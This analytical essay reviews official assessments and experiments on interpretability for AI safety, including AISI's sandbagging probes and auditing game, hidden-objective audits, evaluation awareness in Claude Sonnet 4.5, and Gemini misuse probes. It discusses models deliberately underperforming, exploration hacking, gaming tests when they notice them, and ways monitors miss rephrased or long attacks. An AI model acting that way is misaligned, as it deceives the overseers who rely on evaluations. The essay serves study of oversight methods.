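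The 2026 edition omits some of the ambitions of 2025. The paragraph no longer connects mechanistic interpretability to safety cases, although the introduction to the verification section still says that methods of this general kind can play a central role in them. The chapter on control mentions safety cases in connection with monitoring tools and scalable oversight. The new edition also drops the suggestion that mechanistic methods could check whether unlearning has worked.

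The 2026 edition's summary box lists "unique ways to identify and address manipulation, deception" and other harmful behaviour among the advantages of interpretability, but it also lists doubt about the field's unique value among the challenges. The drafters evidently still believe that looking inside a model is a distinctive kind of investigation, but they are now openly unsure whether it is worthwhile.

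The section on honesty has a smaller revision in the same direction. In 2025, Song and colleagues wrote that mechanistic techniques "can determine" in some cases what a system assesses to be true or false. The 2026 edition says the techniques "can suggest" it. Both editions cite work by Marks, which the later one identifies as a 2023 paper by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark. In that paper, *The Geometry of Truth*, they trained probes to separate true statements from false ones and found that the probes often worked on subjects they hadn't been trained on. The experiment makes it plausible that a model represents truth internally, but it doesn't establish what the model believes in every case, so "can suggest" would have been the more accurate wording in 2025 too.

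Researchers in the cognitive science strand try to understand models using behavioural experiments and ideas from psychology, and don't necessarily look for concepts inside the network. One of the works cited, *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023), uses the fact that language models learn to predict text to work out what mistakes they should make. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was likely, but only 13% of the time when it was unlikely. More recent research investigates whether a model has a stable "persona", a character whose behaviour people could predict in new situations.

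Bengio and colleagues have milder doubts about this strand than about mechanistic interpretability. They consider this strand "unlikely to be sufficient for very strong assurances", but they are unsure whether new mechanistic interpretability techniques add anything to simpler ones.

The two strands also overlap more than the headings suggest. One of the cited persona studies, by Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), appeared on Transformer Circuits, a website that publishes mechanistic interpretability research. A third edition could list a successful combination of the two approaches under either heading.

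### What the pages for policymakers leave out

The 2026 edition opens with an executive summary and a guide to research priorities in seven policy areas, such as cyber misuse, child safety and loss of control. Neither mentions interpretability.

The guide recommends other technical methods, including filters for training data, screening of DNA orders, tests of what happens when someone deliberately retrains a public model to cause harm, and tools to trace where a model came from. Its priorities for loss of control, the area where many researchers have the highest hopes for interpretability, include keeping chains of thought "honest and human-readable" so that people can monitor them. Another list, of priorities that apply to every area, also omits interpretability.

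The 2025 edition had no such pages, so this isn't a demotion, but it is still informative because the guide is the nearest thing to a ranking in the document. The guide is presented as a list of the research that experts consider "most urgent", whereas the main text covers dozens of topics without ranking them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* doesn't explain how that research was selected.

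The guide's treatment of interpretability may have reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. The guide is organised by type of harm, which favours methods with one obvious application. It also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so it puts much of its emphasis on adoption. On child safety, it calls the science "comparatively mature" and identifies standardisation and adoption as the main obstacles. Interpretability is not at that stage, and a summary for busy officials may not be the place for a method of uncertain value.

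Even so, the omission is hard to reconcile with the report's section on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is one of the strongest arguments for reading a model's internals, but the section doesn't make that argument. It treats evaluation awareness as a major obstacle to safety testing and cites the evaluation company Apollo Research, which tested Claude Opus 4.6 and concluded that its own results were not reliable evidence of the model's alignment. The solutions it discusses are to remove the cues that reveal a test, design tests that are harder to game, watch for suspicious behaviour and build controls that are difficult to evade. It also mentions testing a model after small changes to its weights or activations, a white-box method that doesn't require anyone to understand the model.

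### New evidence or new headings

Section 2.3.3 lists five strands of interpretability in the earlier edition and one in the 2026 edition, but much of that difference is reorganisation.

| Topic | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' use of mechanistic methods | Not mentioned in the section | Alignment evaluations, monitoring at runtime | New evidence |
| Practical value of mechanistic methods | To be achieved by beating black-box baselines | "Unclear", with simple mechanistic baselines added | New judgement, no new study cited |
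| What a model assesses to be true | Techniques "can determine" it in some cases | Techniques "can suggest" it | More careful wording |
| Chains of thought | Under interpretability | Under control and monitoring | Reorganisation |
| Attribution to training data | Under interpretability | Under pretraining | Reorganisation, some new studies |
| Explainability | A strand of its own | No paragraph of its own | Not explained |
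| Goals | A strand of its own | Persona research covers part of it | New research, partly |
| Model organisms | A section of their own | No section | Not explained |

The 2026 edition no longer covers chains of thought and training data under interpretability, but interest in these subjects did not fall. The paragraph on chains of thought moved almost word for word, which makes sense because people read a model's reasoning while the model is in use. Chains of thought also gained importance, as they now appear in the guide for policymakers. The paragraph on training data also moved with little change, though it cites new studies of how the choice of data affects a model's behaviour.

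The harsher verdict on mechanistic methods is a real change, but the text gives little sign of why it was made. The new sources in that paragraph are Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a report published with the model) and a study of runtime monitoring by Kramár and colleagues (2026). Bengio and colleagues cite both as examples of the methods in use, so the new evidence is favourable. The sentence that expresses the doubt has no citation. The next one, on the principal goal, cites *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which came out in January 2025, before the first Singapore meeting. Contributors may well have had recent failures in mind, but the document doesn't identify any. The change therefore shows what the drafters had come to think, but is very weak evidence of new experimental results.

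The revision to the section on training data was based on evidence. In 2025, Song and colleagues reported that harmful material in the training data sometimes improved a system's safety and sometimes damaged it. The 2026 edition describes the choice of training data as a way to build strong safeguards, citing an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues (2025). Removing text about biological hazards before training made the model more than ten times as resistant to learning those capabilities later as the standard alternatives did. By contrast, the paragraph on mechanistic interpretability lists uses for the method but cites no case in which it found a flaw that a less resource-intensive method had missed.

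Both editions state that scientists largely don't know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's leading systems have, and that alignment research therefore concentrates on behaviour. The first edition included research on how to define and measure goals, but the second does not. Its research on personas fills this gap only in part, because a consistent character is not the same as a goal.

The loss of the section on model organisms has a more direct effect on readiness. The 2026 Singapore Consensus asks whether mechanistic techniques have practical advantages, and models built with known flaws are among the best ways to find out. Researchers can still build them without a recommendation, but a funder using the 2026 list as a guide would find the question about interpretability and not the kind of experiment most likely to answer it.

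## How ready does the UK AI Security Institute consider interpretability to be?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) considers white-box methods promising, but not yet mature enough to replace other ways of overseeing AI if those fail. It first said this plainly in May 2026. Before then, readers had to infer its view from its research plans, its questions for outside researchers, and its own tests. The tests are the best evidence, because AISI mostly runs them on models with a known flaw.

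Plans are harder to interpret, because an agency may leave out a method either because it is too immature or because companies already have teams working on it. AISI favours work that a government body is well placed to do, and it doesn't publish all of its methods and aims, so a method's absence from its agenda is weak evidence that AISI considers it immature. A list of open questions is more informative because it shows what the agency doesn't yet know, such as whether a lie detector works on stronger models.

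### The plans of spring 2025

In March 2025, AISI outlined its research on technical solutions in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*. It said future control measures, which are safeguards meant to hold even if a model tries to get around them, "might include" linear probes, the simplest kind of probe. Other candidates included groups of AI monitors and layered audits, and AISI didn't say which it expected to work best.

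Interpretability appears by name in the part on alignment, the attempt to make a model's aims match what people intend. The goal there, which AISI calls "interpretability for worst-case guarantees", is much more ambitious. Suppose a trained model makes the wrong choice once in every thousand actions. Over a million actions it makes about a thousand mistakes, and if these fall at random, most will probably do little damage. But a model that could choose when to fail might, with the same error rate, save all thousand failures for the moments when they would do the most harm. AISI wanted a way to rule this out. It presented this as a problem it was keen to fund research on, not one that existing tools could solve.

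The full agenda, AISI's *Our Research Agenda* (2025), followed on 6 May. It has detailed sections on ten subjects, from cyber misuse to alignment, and none of them is interpretability. The word itself occurs only twice, both times under alignment. White-box methods of any kind have the following uses:

| Part of the agenda | Method | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous systems | Linear probes for deception or truthfulness | Dealing with sandbagging |
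| Control | Linear probes | A possible part of future control measures |
| Control | Activation steering | Stopping AI systems from colluding |
| Alignment | Interpretability aimed at "eliciting bad contexts" | Filling a gap in a safety case |
| Alignment | Interpretability alongside learning theory | Making sure that a model explores enough during training |

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, which could lead evaluators to think a dangerous model is harmless. Activation steering means pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction while it runs. In the section on misuse, "white-box" describes only attackers' access to a model whose weights are public.

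Detecting sandbagging is the most concrete of these uses. AISI wrote that it was already investigating probes for this purpose, and that they might be cheaper or more effective than the alternatives. It also considered it "essential" to compare probes with black-box methods, such as having another model read the chain of thought. This requirement was more lenient than the Singapore demand that new techniques beat black-box baselines, because AISI expected each type of method to have advantages in different situations.

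So the agenda contains no programme for understanding how models work in general. AISI wanted white-box tools for a few specific jobs, mostly in the future. The agenda doesn't explain this choice. AISI may have had a low opinion of the field's readiness, or it may have thought it sensible to leave general research to the companies that build the largest models, since they have full access to them.

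### What a safety case would need from interpretability

The day after the agenda came out, AISI's Alignment Team published a much franker companion post, in which it wrote that "no known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI). The claim applies to interpretability along with every other known technique, which implies that AISI knew of no interpretability method that could reliably make such systems safe.

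The team planned to find the gaps by sketching safety cases. A sketch lists everything a developer would have to show, including the steps nobody can yet support. AISI would then look for outside researchers to work on those steps.

Its main example uses debate, a training method in which AI systems play a game that honest and accurate answers are supposed to win. A developer relying on this method would have to defend four claims:

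- Training has taught the system to play the game well.
- The game really does reward correct answers.
- The system will behave similarly once people are using it.
- It is safe enough for the system to be correct most of the time.

Interpretability could help with the claim about playing well. A model might avoid trying some behaviours during training so that they are never reinforced, which researchers call exploration hacking. Training would then appear finished even though the model had not learned the best strategy. The team thinks that ruling this out "likely requires some whitebox understanding". It calls mechanistic interpretability a popular route to that understanding, but says it is unclear whether the research will scale to advanced models. The team offers learning theory, the mathematical study of what training produces, as an alternative and is optimistic about some versions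 of it.

This doubt is somewhat credible because the team's own plan needs a white-box result to work. But the team cites no failed experiment, and its heavy reliance on theory, including complexity theory and game theory, may have inclined it to prefer a mathematical solution.

The problem of "eliciting bad contexts" is relevant to the claim about behaviour after release. The task is to work out from a model's internals which situations would make it act maliciously, so that developers could train it on those situations before anyone encounters them. AISI likes this problem because researchers might solve it without "full neural network decompilation" (reverse-engineering the whole network).

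That requires less than a complete explanation of a model, but it is still very demanding, because the claim that no bad contexts exist covers every possible input.

### The questions AISI wants answered

AISI also runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside research. Its *Interpretability* page sets out four problems. For most of them, it separates questions that researchers have begun to study from questions on which AISI knew of no earlier work.

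**Lie detection** is the problem closest to AISI's own experiments. Researchers can already train probes that separate true statements from false ones, but AISI asks whether these probes detect the intention to deceive. A probe might instead respond to any false statement, including an honest mistake, or track what the model thinks the user believes. AISI also asks whether detectors that work on weaker models will work on more capable ones, and how well they will work if developers train a model against them, on purpose or by accident.

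The most ambitious question is whether there are "universal lying mechanisms", internal processes that even a very advanced system would have to use to deceive anyone. Monitoring these mechanisms, if they exist, could provide strong evidence of honesty. If they don't, a probe might detect no deception only because it is monitoring the wrong processes.

Some surprisingly basic questions remain untested, such as whether a group of detectors outperforms a single probe. Suppose three detectors each miss 30% of lies. If their failures are independent, all three will miss the same lie only 2.7% of the time. If they were trained on the same examples, they may well fail together, in which case the second and third detectors will add little. AISI also suggests questioning a model while monitoring its activations, so that evaluators can choose exactly which claim to check.

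The **interpretability for future models** problem mainly concerns sparse autoencoders and similar tools. AISI wants these tools to be cheaper to train, and it warns that known faults may stop them from being useful for safety. One fault is that features can have "holes". For example, features for a word's first letter stayed off for some words that start with that letter.

AISI also worries that current successes may not last. A very capable system might use concepts that people don't have, so AISI proposes testing interpretability tools on chess programs that play better than any human and on large models of biological data. Future systems might also do much of their reasoning in their activations and write down little of it, which would leave people with little text from which to name a feature.

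AISI also asks on the page whether AI agents that audit a model's behaviour could go on to diagnose the cause of that behaviour inside the model. It treats this as an open question, whereas the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 said there was "no clear barrier" to scaling up automated interpretability, a similar idea.

AISI is bluntest about interventions, which alter a model's internal representations while it runs. It writes that some early studies hint at ways to do this, but "none have yet been shown to be a reliable, central technique". Many of the uses it suggests would help AISI test models. For example, evaluators could suppress a model's awareness that it is in a test, or change what it believes about its situation and see whether it misbehaves. If this worked, behavioural tests would be far more trustworthy. AISI also proposes rewording a test until the model's internal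 pattern for "this is a test" becomes weak, which would not require altering the model.

The last problem is again **eliciting bad contexts**, which seems to be the least developed. AISI asks whether any existing approach could find hidden behaviours from a single prompt, and whether a method for finding text that strongly activates one internal pattern would also work for the features of a sparse autoencoder. It says a solution might be useful "in theory".

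### Testing probes on models that underperform

AISI set up a White Box Control team to work on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. *Why we're working on white box control* (July 2025) says that an intentional mistake can look exactly like an honest one, even to someone who reads the full chain of thought. AISI describes white-box control as an application of mechanistic interpretability, but most of the team's results concern probes, which can work even if nobody understands the model.

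Bloom, Cooney and colleagues (2025) reported early results in *White Box Control at UK AISI* and asked readers to treat them like a colleague's lab notes. They first instructed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to underperform on tests of general knowledge, security, mathematics and other subjects. To detect this sandbagging, they used a probe trained on true and false statements rather than on examples of sandbagging. The baseline was a second language model that read the first one's reasoning for signs of deliberate failure. The probe did very well throughout, while the second model seemed to do worse as the tasks got harder.

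The comparison wasn't entirely fair. The team hid the instruction to underperform from the second model, because seeing it would have given the answer away, but traces of the instruction may have remained in the activations the probe examined. A reader commented that the probe could be detecting the instruction rather than any thinking about sandbagging. Another participant, who had been fairly confident that the probe detected something like lying, conceded that the evidence for this wasn't strong.

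The team then tested a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, on 78 computer security puzzles that required tools. The model solved 46% of them normally and 26% when told to do badly. The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen case of sandbagging higher than a randomly chosen honest attempt. Guessing would give an AUROC of 50%. The second model achieved 74%, and the probes achieved between 97% and 99%.

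That is an impressive lead, but only 17 attempts counted as sandbagging. AUROC also doesn't indicate where to set the alarm threshold. The team chose one that would flag 1% of ordinary chats. On the puzzles, it caught 15 of the 17 sandbagging attempts (88%) and wrongly flagged 2% of the honest ones. With so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 64% to 99%.

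Even if both figures are right, the probe would be hard to use where sandbagging is rare. If 10 in every 1,000 attempts involved sandbagging, the probe would catch about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 20 honest attempts, so roughly two-thirds of its alarms would be false. That might be good enough to decide which transcripts a person should read, but not to accuse a developer's model of hiding its abilities.

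The researchers had expected their results from the small model to carry over to the larger one, and were disappointed that the probe worked less well there, even on simple tasks. They didn't know whether the cause was the model's size or some other difference. They also trained four models to underperform, instead of telling them to, and the probes did worse on these as well, though by different amounts. The probes' outputs also became harder to interpret.

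AISI also searched its own records for sandbagging and found no sign of it in a sample of 2,700 agent runs from tests between January and March 2025. The search used a black-box method, in which Claude Sonnet 4 read the transcripts. The researchers relied on the chain of thought for this question, the only one about real models in real tests, because they reasoned that current systems would probably have to think out loud before they could sandbag.

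### An auditing game that the auditors lost

The hardest test came in December 2025, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025). A red team produced five versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Two sandbagged, hiding their abilities on some tests, while the other three were honest but had harmless quirks that could make them look suspicious. A blue team had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how many there were.

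To win, a blue team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any honest model was. It also had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee could follow. A real auditor would need similar evidence, since a company is unlikely to delay a release because of a score that nobody can explain.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, question the models and use probes. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. Tossing a coin for each model would have classified two or three correctly on average.

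Taylor and colleagues blame this mostly on the black-box methods, which the blue team trusted too much. The probes did better, correctly flagging one of the sandbaggers across many tests, but they also flagged the harmless quirks. The blue team found the probes' scores hard to calibrate, check and explain, so they couldn't tell when to trust them.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training a sandbagger on one correct worked example from a test restored its full performance on that test. This was the team's most effective way of detecting sandbagging, and it exposed the sandbagger they had missed. But the training sometimes improved honest models too, and the final score was still only two out of five.

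The success of that training is the most awkward result for interpretability, because the training requires access to the model's weights but no understanding of what is inside. An evaluator who only wants to know how capable a model is could use it without asking whether the model was hiding anything. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a blog post about the study, gives two reasons to keep working on detection. Training may be impractical for open-ended tasks that have no perfect answer to demonstrate, and a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

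According to the same post, probes and sparse autoencoders "were useful for identifying sandbagging" but were fragile. This is generous to the autoencoders, because the researchers tried them only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. In the paper, the researchers caution that success under those conditions is not strong evidence that the blue team could have won.

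The game was also small, with one blue team and ten models, including those in a practice round. The red team trained the underperformance in directly. A model that had to reason about when to underperform might be easier to catch, because its reasoning could give it away. The results therefore show that AISI's probes could fail against a determined opponent, but they don't provide a failure rate for ordinary use.

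### "Not yet mature enough"

AISI's next major publication, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), contains little about white-box methods. It covers two years of testing on more than 30 advanced systems. Its introduction lists six kinds of evaluation, such as automatically graded questions and studies of human users, all of which measure what models do or how they affect people. According to the executive summary, models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but there was no evidence yet that they tried to do so spontaneously. The trade association techUK reports in *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* that AISI also warned that its methods for detecting sandbagging might become less effective as models improve.

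The clearest verdict came in May 2026 in *Loss of Oversight*, which studied how people oversee AI systems and how that might become harder. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, academia and non-profit organisations, reviewed the literature and added their own analysis. Jordan Taylor and Joseph Bloom had both worked on the auditing game, so they knew the problems with probes first-hand.

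The executive summary, which Taylor posted online, calls white-box methods "a promising backstop" that is not yet mature enough to compensate for losses elsewhere. Unlike most official texts of 2025, it distinguishes between simple and advanced techniques. Simple techniques such as probes are beginning to appear in some commercial systems. Auditors use more advanced techniques experimentally, but these are not yet ready for "broad safety-critical uses".

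Taylor and colleagues consider the chain of thought the most informative thing to monitor at present, but they think changes in how companies train and build models threaten it. In their view, white-box tools couldn't yet replace it if people could no longer read a model's reasoning. That is close to a statement of readiness in the strict sense, though it depends on what else is available. The report still recommends that developers use probes now as one layer of protection among several.

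The report also partly provides the grading that the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus lack. It rates the ways oversight could deteriorate by likelihood and severity, and defines "likely" as a 55–75% chance. But it rates only these threats, and describes the maturity of the methods in ordinary prose.

AISI's optimism seems hard to square with the results of its auditing game. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the blog post that accompanied the report, states that existing techniques largely work well for today's systems. Five months earlier, AISI's blue team had misjudged three of the five models even on its best attempt. In a note that gives only his personal opinion, Taylor suggests an explanation. He thinks auditors can usually find a hidden goal, using white-box techniques among others, if the model is aware of having it, but have much more trouble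 if it isn't. He puts the most difficult sandbagging models in the second group. If he is right, a probe for deception may miss such a model because nothing inside it corresponds to an intention to deceive. His explanation is plausible, but testing it would require an experiment that varied only the model's awareness.

White-box methods may also become less reliable. Taylor recommends measuring whether a model's internal concepts shift during further training, because a shift might make effective tools harder to build. The experts disagreed about how much future models will rely on concepts that people don't share. The Alignment Project's list already included both concerns in some form.

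By December 2025 the sandbagging work belonged to the Model Transparency team, which Bloom leads. The team is named after a problem rather than a type of method, and its remit is broader than White Box Control's. In AISI's recruitment notice *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* (deadline 7 June 2026), the team describes its task as keeping evaluations and monitoring reliable as models become less transparent, using both white-box and black-box methods. It also reviews leading developers' safety cases.

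The first project in the notice is a benchmark for how well people can monitor chains of thought. AISI has access to the reasoning of models from several companies for this work. Another project would use probes, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles (language models that answer questions about another model's activations) to find misalignment that behavioural tests miss. Experience with interpretability helps applicants but is not required. AISI evidently thinks the methods are worth paying people to develop, though it no longer has a team that works only on them, at least by name.

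*Updates on AISI's work*, AISI's list of its posts up to 26 October 2026, includes no later edition of the May 2025 agenda and no second Trends Report. *Loss of Oversight* is therefore the best guide to AISI's current opinion. The agenda, which AISI called a snapshot, is now a poor guide.

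## Did the experimental evidence bear the verdicts out?

Experiments since January 2025 have mostly confirmed the official doubts about sparse autoencoders. Probes have proved more useful than the official texts suggested, and Google DeepMind now runs them in Gemini, its main language model, to detect misuse. Auditors have used white-box methods to find problems that behavioural tests missed, but it is hard to find a case where this changed a company's decision to release a model.

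### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) appeared in January 2025, the same month as the first full International AI Safety Report. It compared autoencoders with a range of less compute-intensive methods on two tasks, detecting whether a text contains a given concept and steering a model so that its answers include the concept. The tests used two small open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and lists of 500 concepts. The concepts came from the published labels of autoencoder features, which should have favoured the autoencoders.

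A language model wrote texts with and without each concept, including traps in which a related word had a different meaning. Methods that needed training got 144 examples per concept. The table shows some of the average scores. Detection scores are AUROCs, where guessing would score 0.5. For steering, another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept. The overall score also runs from 0 to 2 and is zero if any of the three ratings is zero.

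| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

"Difference in means" is one of the simplest white-box methods. Researchers average the activations for texts that contain a concept, subtract the average for texts that don't, and then measure activations along the resulting direction or push them along it. This method beat the autoencoders on both tasks. Even counting words, which ignores the model's internals, detected concepts far better than the autoencoder features with published labels. Word counting may have had an unfair advantage, since a language model asked to write about a concept tends to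 use predictable vocabulary, but that doesn't explain why the autoencoders lost to the other white-box methods.

Bad labels explain part of it. An automated system produced the published labels, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it tended to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced these labels with ones based on Stack Exchange posts, which users had tagged by subject. They looked for features that were active on posts with one tag and mostly inactive on others, discarded features with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these features worked nearly as well as LoRA, a form of further training that takes relatively little compute, but not as well as prompting.

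That is a fair but limited correction to *AxBench*. Jørgensen and Hansen selected the concepts that the autoencoders handled best, but a developer who wants to suppress deception has to work with that concept even if the autoencoder handles it poorly. Their approach also needs labelled data, so it loses the autoencoder's main advantage over a probe.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions in which autoencoders ought to help. If an autoencoder's features correspond to real concepts, a probe built on a few of them should need fewer examples and be harder to mislead. The team assembled 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they tried several methods and kept the one that did best on validation data, as a practitioner might. They then tested whether adding autoencoder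 probes to the options improved results on new data.

Under normal conditions, the procedure chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The autoencoders gave no meaningful improvement when training data was scarce, when one answer was much more common than the other, or when some labels were wrong. They often did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data, for example by being in another language. These results also weaken the argument that autoencoders can be useful alongside better methods, but they don't refute it. The procedure chose one method for each whole task, so an autoencoder might still catch individual cases that the other methods miss.

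The team had hoped for a different result. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a stronger baseline. This casts doubt on earlier successes too, because many came from studies with weak baselines or none.

### Google DeepMind changes its priorities

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the comparison closest to an actual safety task. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks. They used 4,046 examples for training and 3,850 from other datasets for testing, with jailbreaks absent from the training data. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

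An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training data. A probe that used about 20 could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar examples. The team wondered whether the autoencoders had seen too little chat data, and training them further on chats closed about half the gap.

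The researchers also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, and it did worse than a probe trained on the originals. The reconstruction had apparently lost information relevant to harmful intent, which helped to explain the other results.

Such losses also raise doubts about whether the features are the model's real concepts. Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to check against, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial data made from known features. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Real activations may have a different structure, so the figure doesn't apply directly to a model like Claude. The result is still better evidence that current methods are unreliable than the 2018 experiments on image classifiers that the January 2025 Report cited.

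These results changed a decision about research, though not one about a model. Smith and colleagues gave fundamental work on autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. In December 2025 the same team wrote in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had gone further and abandoned the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It would now choose a safety problem, try the simplest methods first and measure progress on a concrete task. The team wrote that it was disappointed with the progress of the more ambitious work, including its own.

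A team that has spent much of a year on a method has reasons to defend it, so this judgement carries more weight than it would from an outside critic. Google DeepMind still considers autoencoders a powerful way to discover things that nobody thought to look for, but it recommends building a labelled dataset instead when researchers know what they want to find.

### Finding what nobody told the auditors

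Tools that find the unexpected are well suited to audits. In early 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the system that scores a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) reports that three teams found it, using sparse autoencoders along with behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read the answers, did not find it.

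This experiment provided some of the best evidence for interpretability from 2025, and Google DeepMind counts extracting a hidden goal as a success of autoencoders. But the successful teams could also search the training data, so the experiment shows the value of deep access more clearly than the value of interpretability. AISI's auditors also had white-box tools but misjudged most of the models in their own game. In both games, researchers created the problem on purpose, and no product depended on the outcome.

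A stronger case came before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, when, according to Google DeepMind, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the activations associated with recognising tests and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%.

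Here a white-box method changed the result of an evaluation, rather than only supporting a conclusion that other tests had already reached. Anthropic still released the model, so there is no sign that this changed the final decision. The intervention itself may also have caused some of the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of this kind of work.

The more elaborate methods also contributed little to the success. The best direction came from the difference between the model's activations on only two contrasting prompts, and the autoencoders did not improve on it. Google DeepMind says the project was not mechanistic interpretability, because its main result was a useful intervention rather than an explanation of how the model recognised tests.

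Anthropic continued to use interpretability in its system cards in 2026, including the one for Claude Opus 4.6. The 2026 Singapore Consensus cites that card but does not mention Anthropic delaying a release or adding a safeguard as a result, so by its account the interpretability analysis was supporting evidence. The analysis may deserve more weight, because Apollo Research found its own behavioural tests of this model unreliable, and internal analysis has to do more than supplement such tests.

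### Probes in Gemini

The clearest practical use of a model's internals is a much less ambitious one, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes for this purpose. The probes read activations that Gemini computes anyway, so they add almost no computation to an answer, whereas having a second language model of similar ability read everything could double the computation.

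The team found that methods that did well on short prompts could fail badly on long ones. A simple linear probe scores each word and averages the scores, so 50 harmful words in 900,000 words of harmless code contribute less than 0.01% of the average. In the tests, such a probe missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long prompts.

Using the highest score instead of the average fixes that problem but can cause false alarms, because a few of a million harmless words will probably look suspicious. One such design caught every long attack but wrongly flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The team selected a probe that averages the scores within windows of ten words or word fragments and then takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless long prompts.

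Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with language models instructed to classify the same requests. They combined the different types of error into one figure, counting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as much as missed attacks. By this measure the selected probe had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.71% for the smaller Flash Lite. The paper claims at one point that a probe outperformed all the language models, but Flash and Pro had lower errors than every probe in its results. Its more careful claim elsewhere, that the performance is comparable, is fair. The probe also cost over 10,000 times less to run.

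Combining the probe with Flash worked best. The probe decided the clear cases, and Flash read the roughly 8% of requests for which the probe's result was inconclusive. This gave a lower error than either method alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash on everything, though the team warns that the uncertainty is wide. The 2025 Singapore demand that new techniques "beat" black-box baselines didn't allow for this kind of combination. A probe that is slightly worse than a language model can be very useful if it lets a company monitor traffic it couldn't otherwise afford to check.

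The techniques are weak against determined attackers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as parts of stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

Still, this work passes the test of readiness that most interpretability research fails, because Google DeepMind decided, based on it, to put probes into the public version of Gemini. The probes assess individual requests, however, not whether Gemini itself is safe. Security experts can label thousands of cyberattack requests to train a probe, but nobody has a comparable collection of cases in which a real model secretly meant to deceive its developer. A probe for deception therefore has to be trained on substitutes, such as models that researchers have instructed or trained to deceive.

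### Why 99% accuracy isn't enough

False alarms would be a problem for AISI's sandbagging probe, and they become a much bigger one when a detector looks for something even rarer. Suppose a company handles a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and its probe catches 99% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

The probe catches 99 harmful exchanges and misses one. But there are 999,900 harmless exchanges, and 1% of those is 9,999. So the share of alarms that are true is

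$$\frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 1\%$$

If a person needs five minutes to check each flagged exchange, the company has to pay for about 840 hours of work to find 99 harmful ones. If the company instead blocks every flagged exchange automatically, it blocks about 100 harmless exchanges for each harmful one.

Laboratory tests rarely reveal this problem, because researchers usually include far more positive cases than a company would see. If half the exchanges were harmful, 99% of the same probe's alarms would be true. Wu and colleagues ran a harder version of their detection test, in which only about 1% of the texts contained the concept. At that rate, half of this probe's alarms would be true, but harmful exchanges in the example are a hundred times rarer than that.

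The false-alarm rate in the example would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% for half the alarms to be true. Google DeepMind's selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3%. The company could make either method flag fewer prompts, but that method would then miss more attacks.

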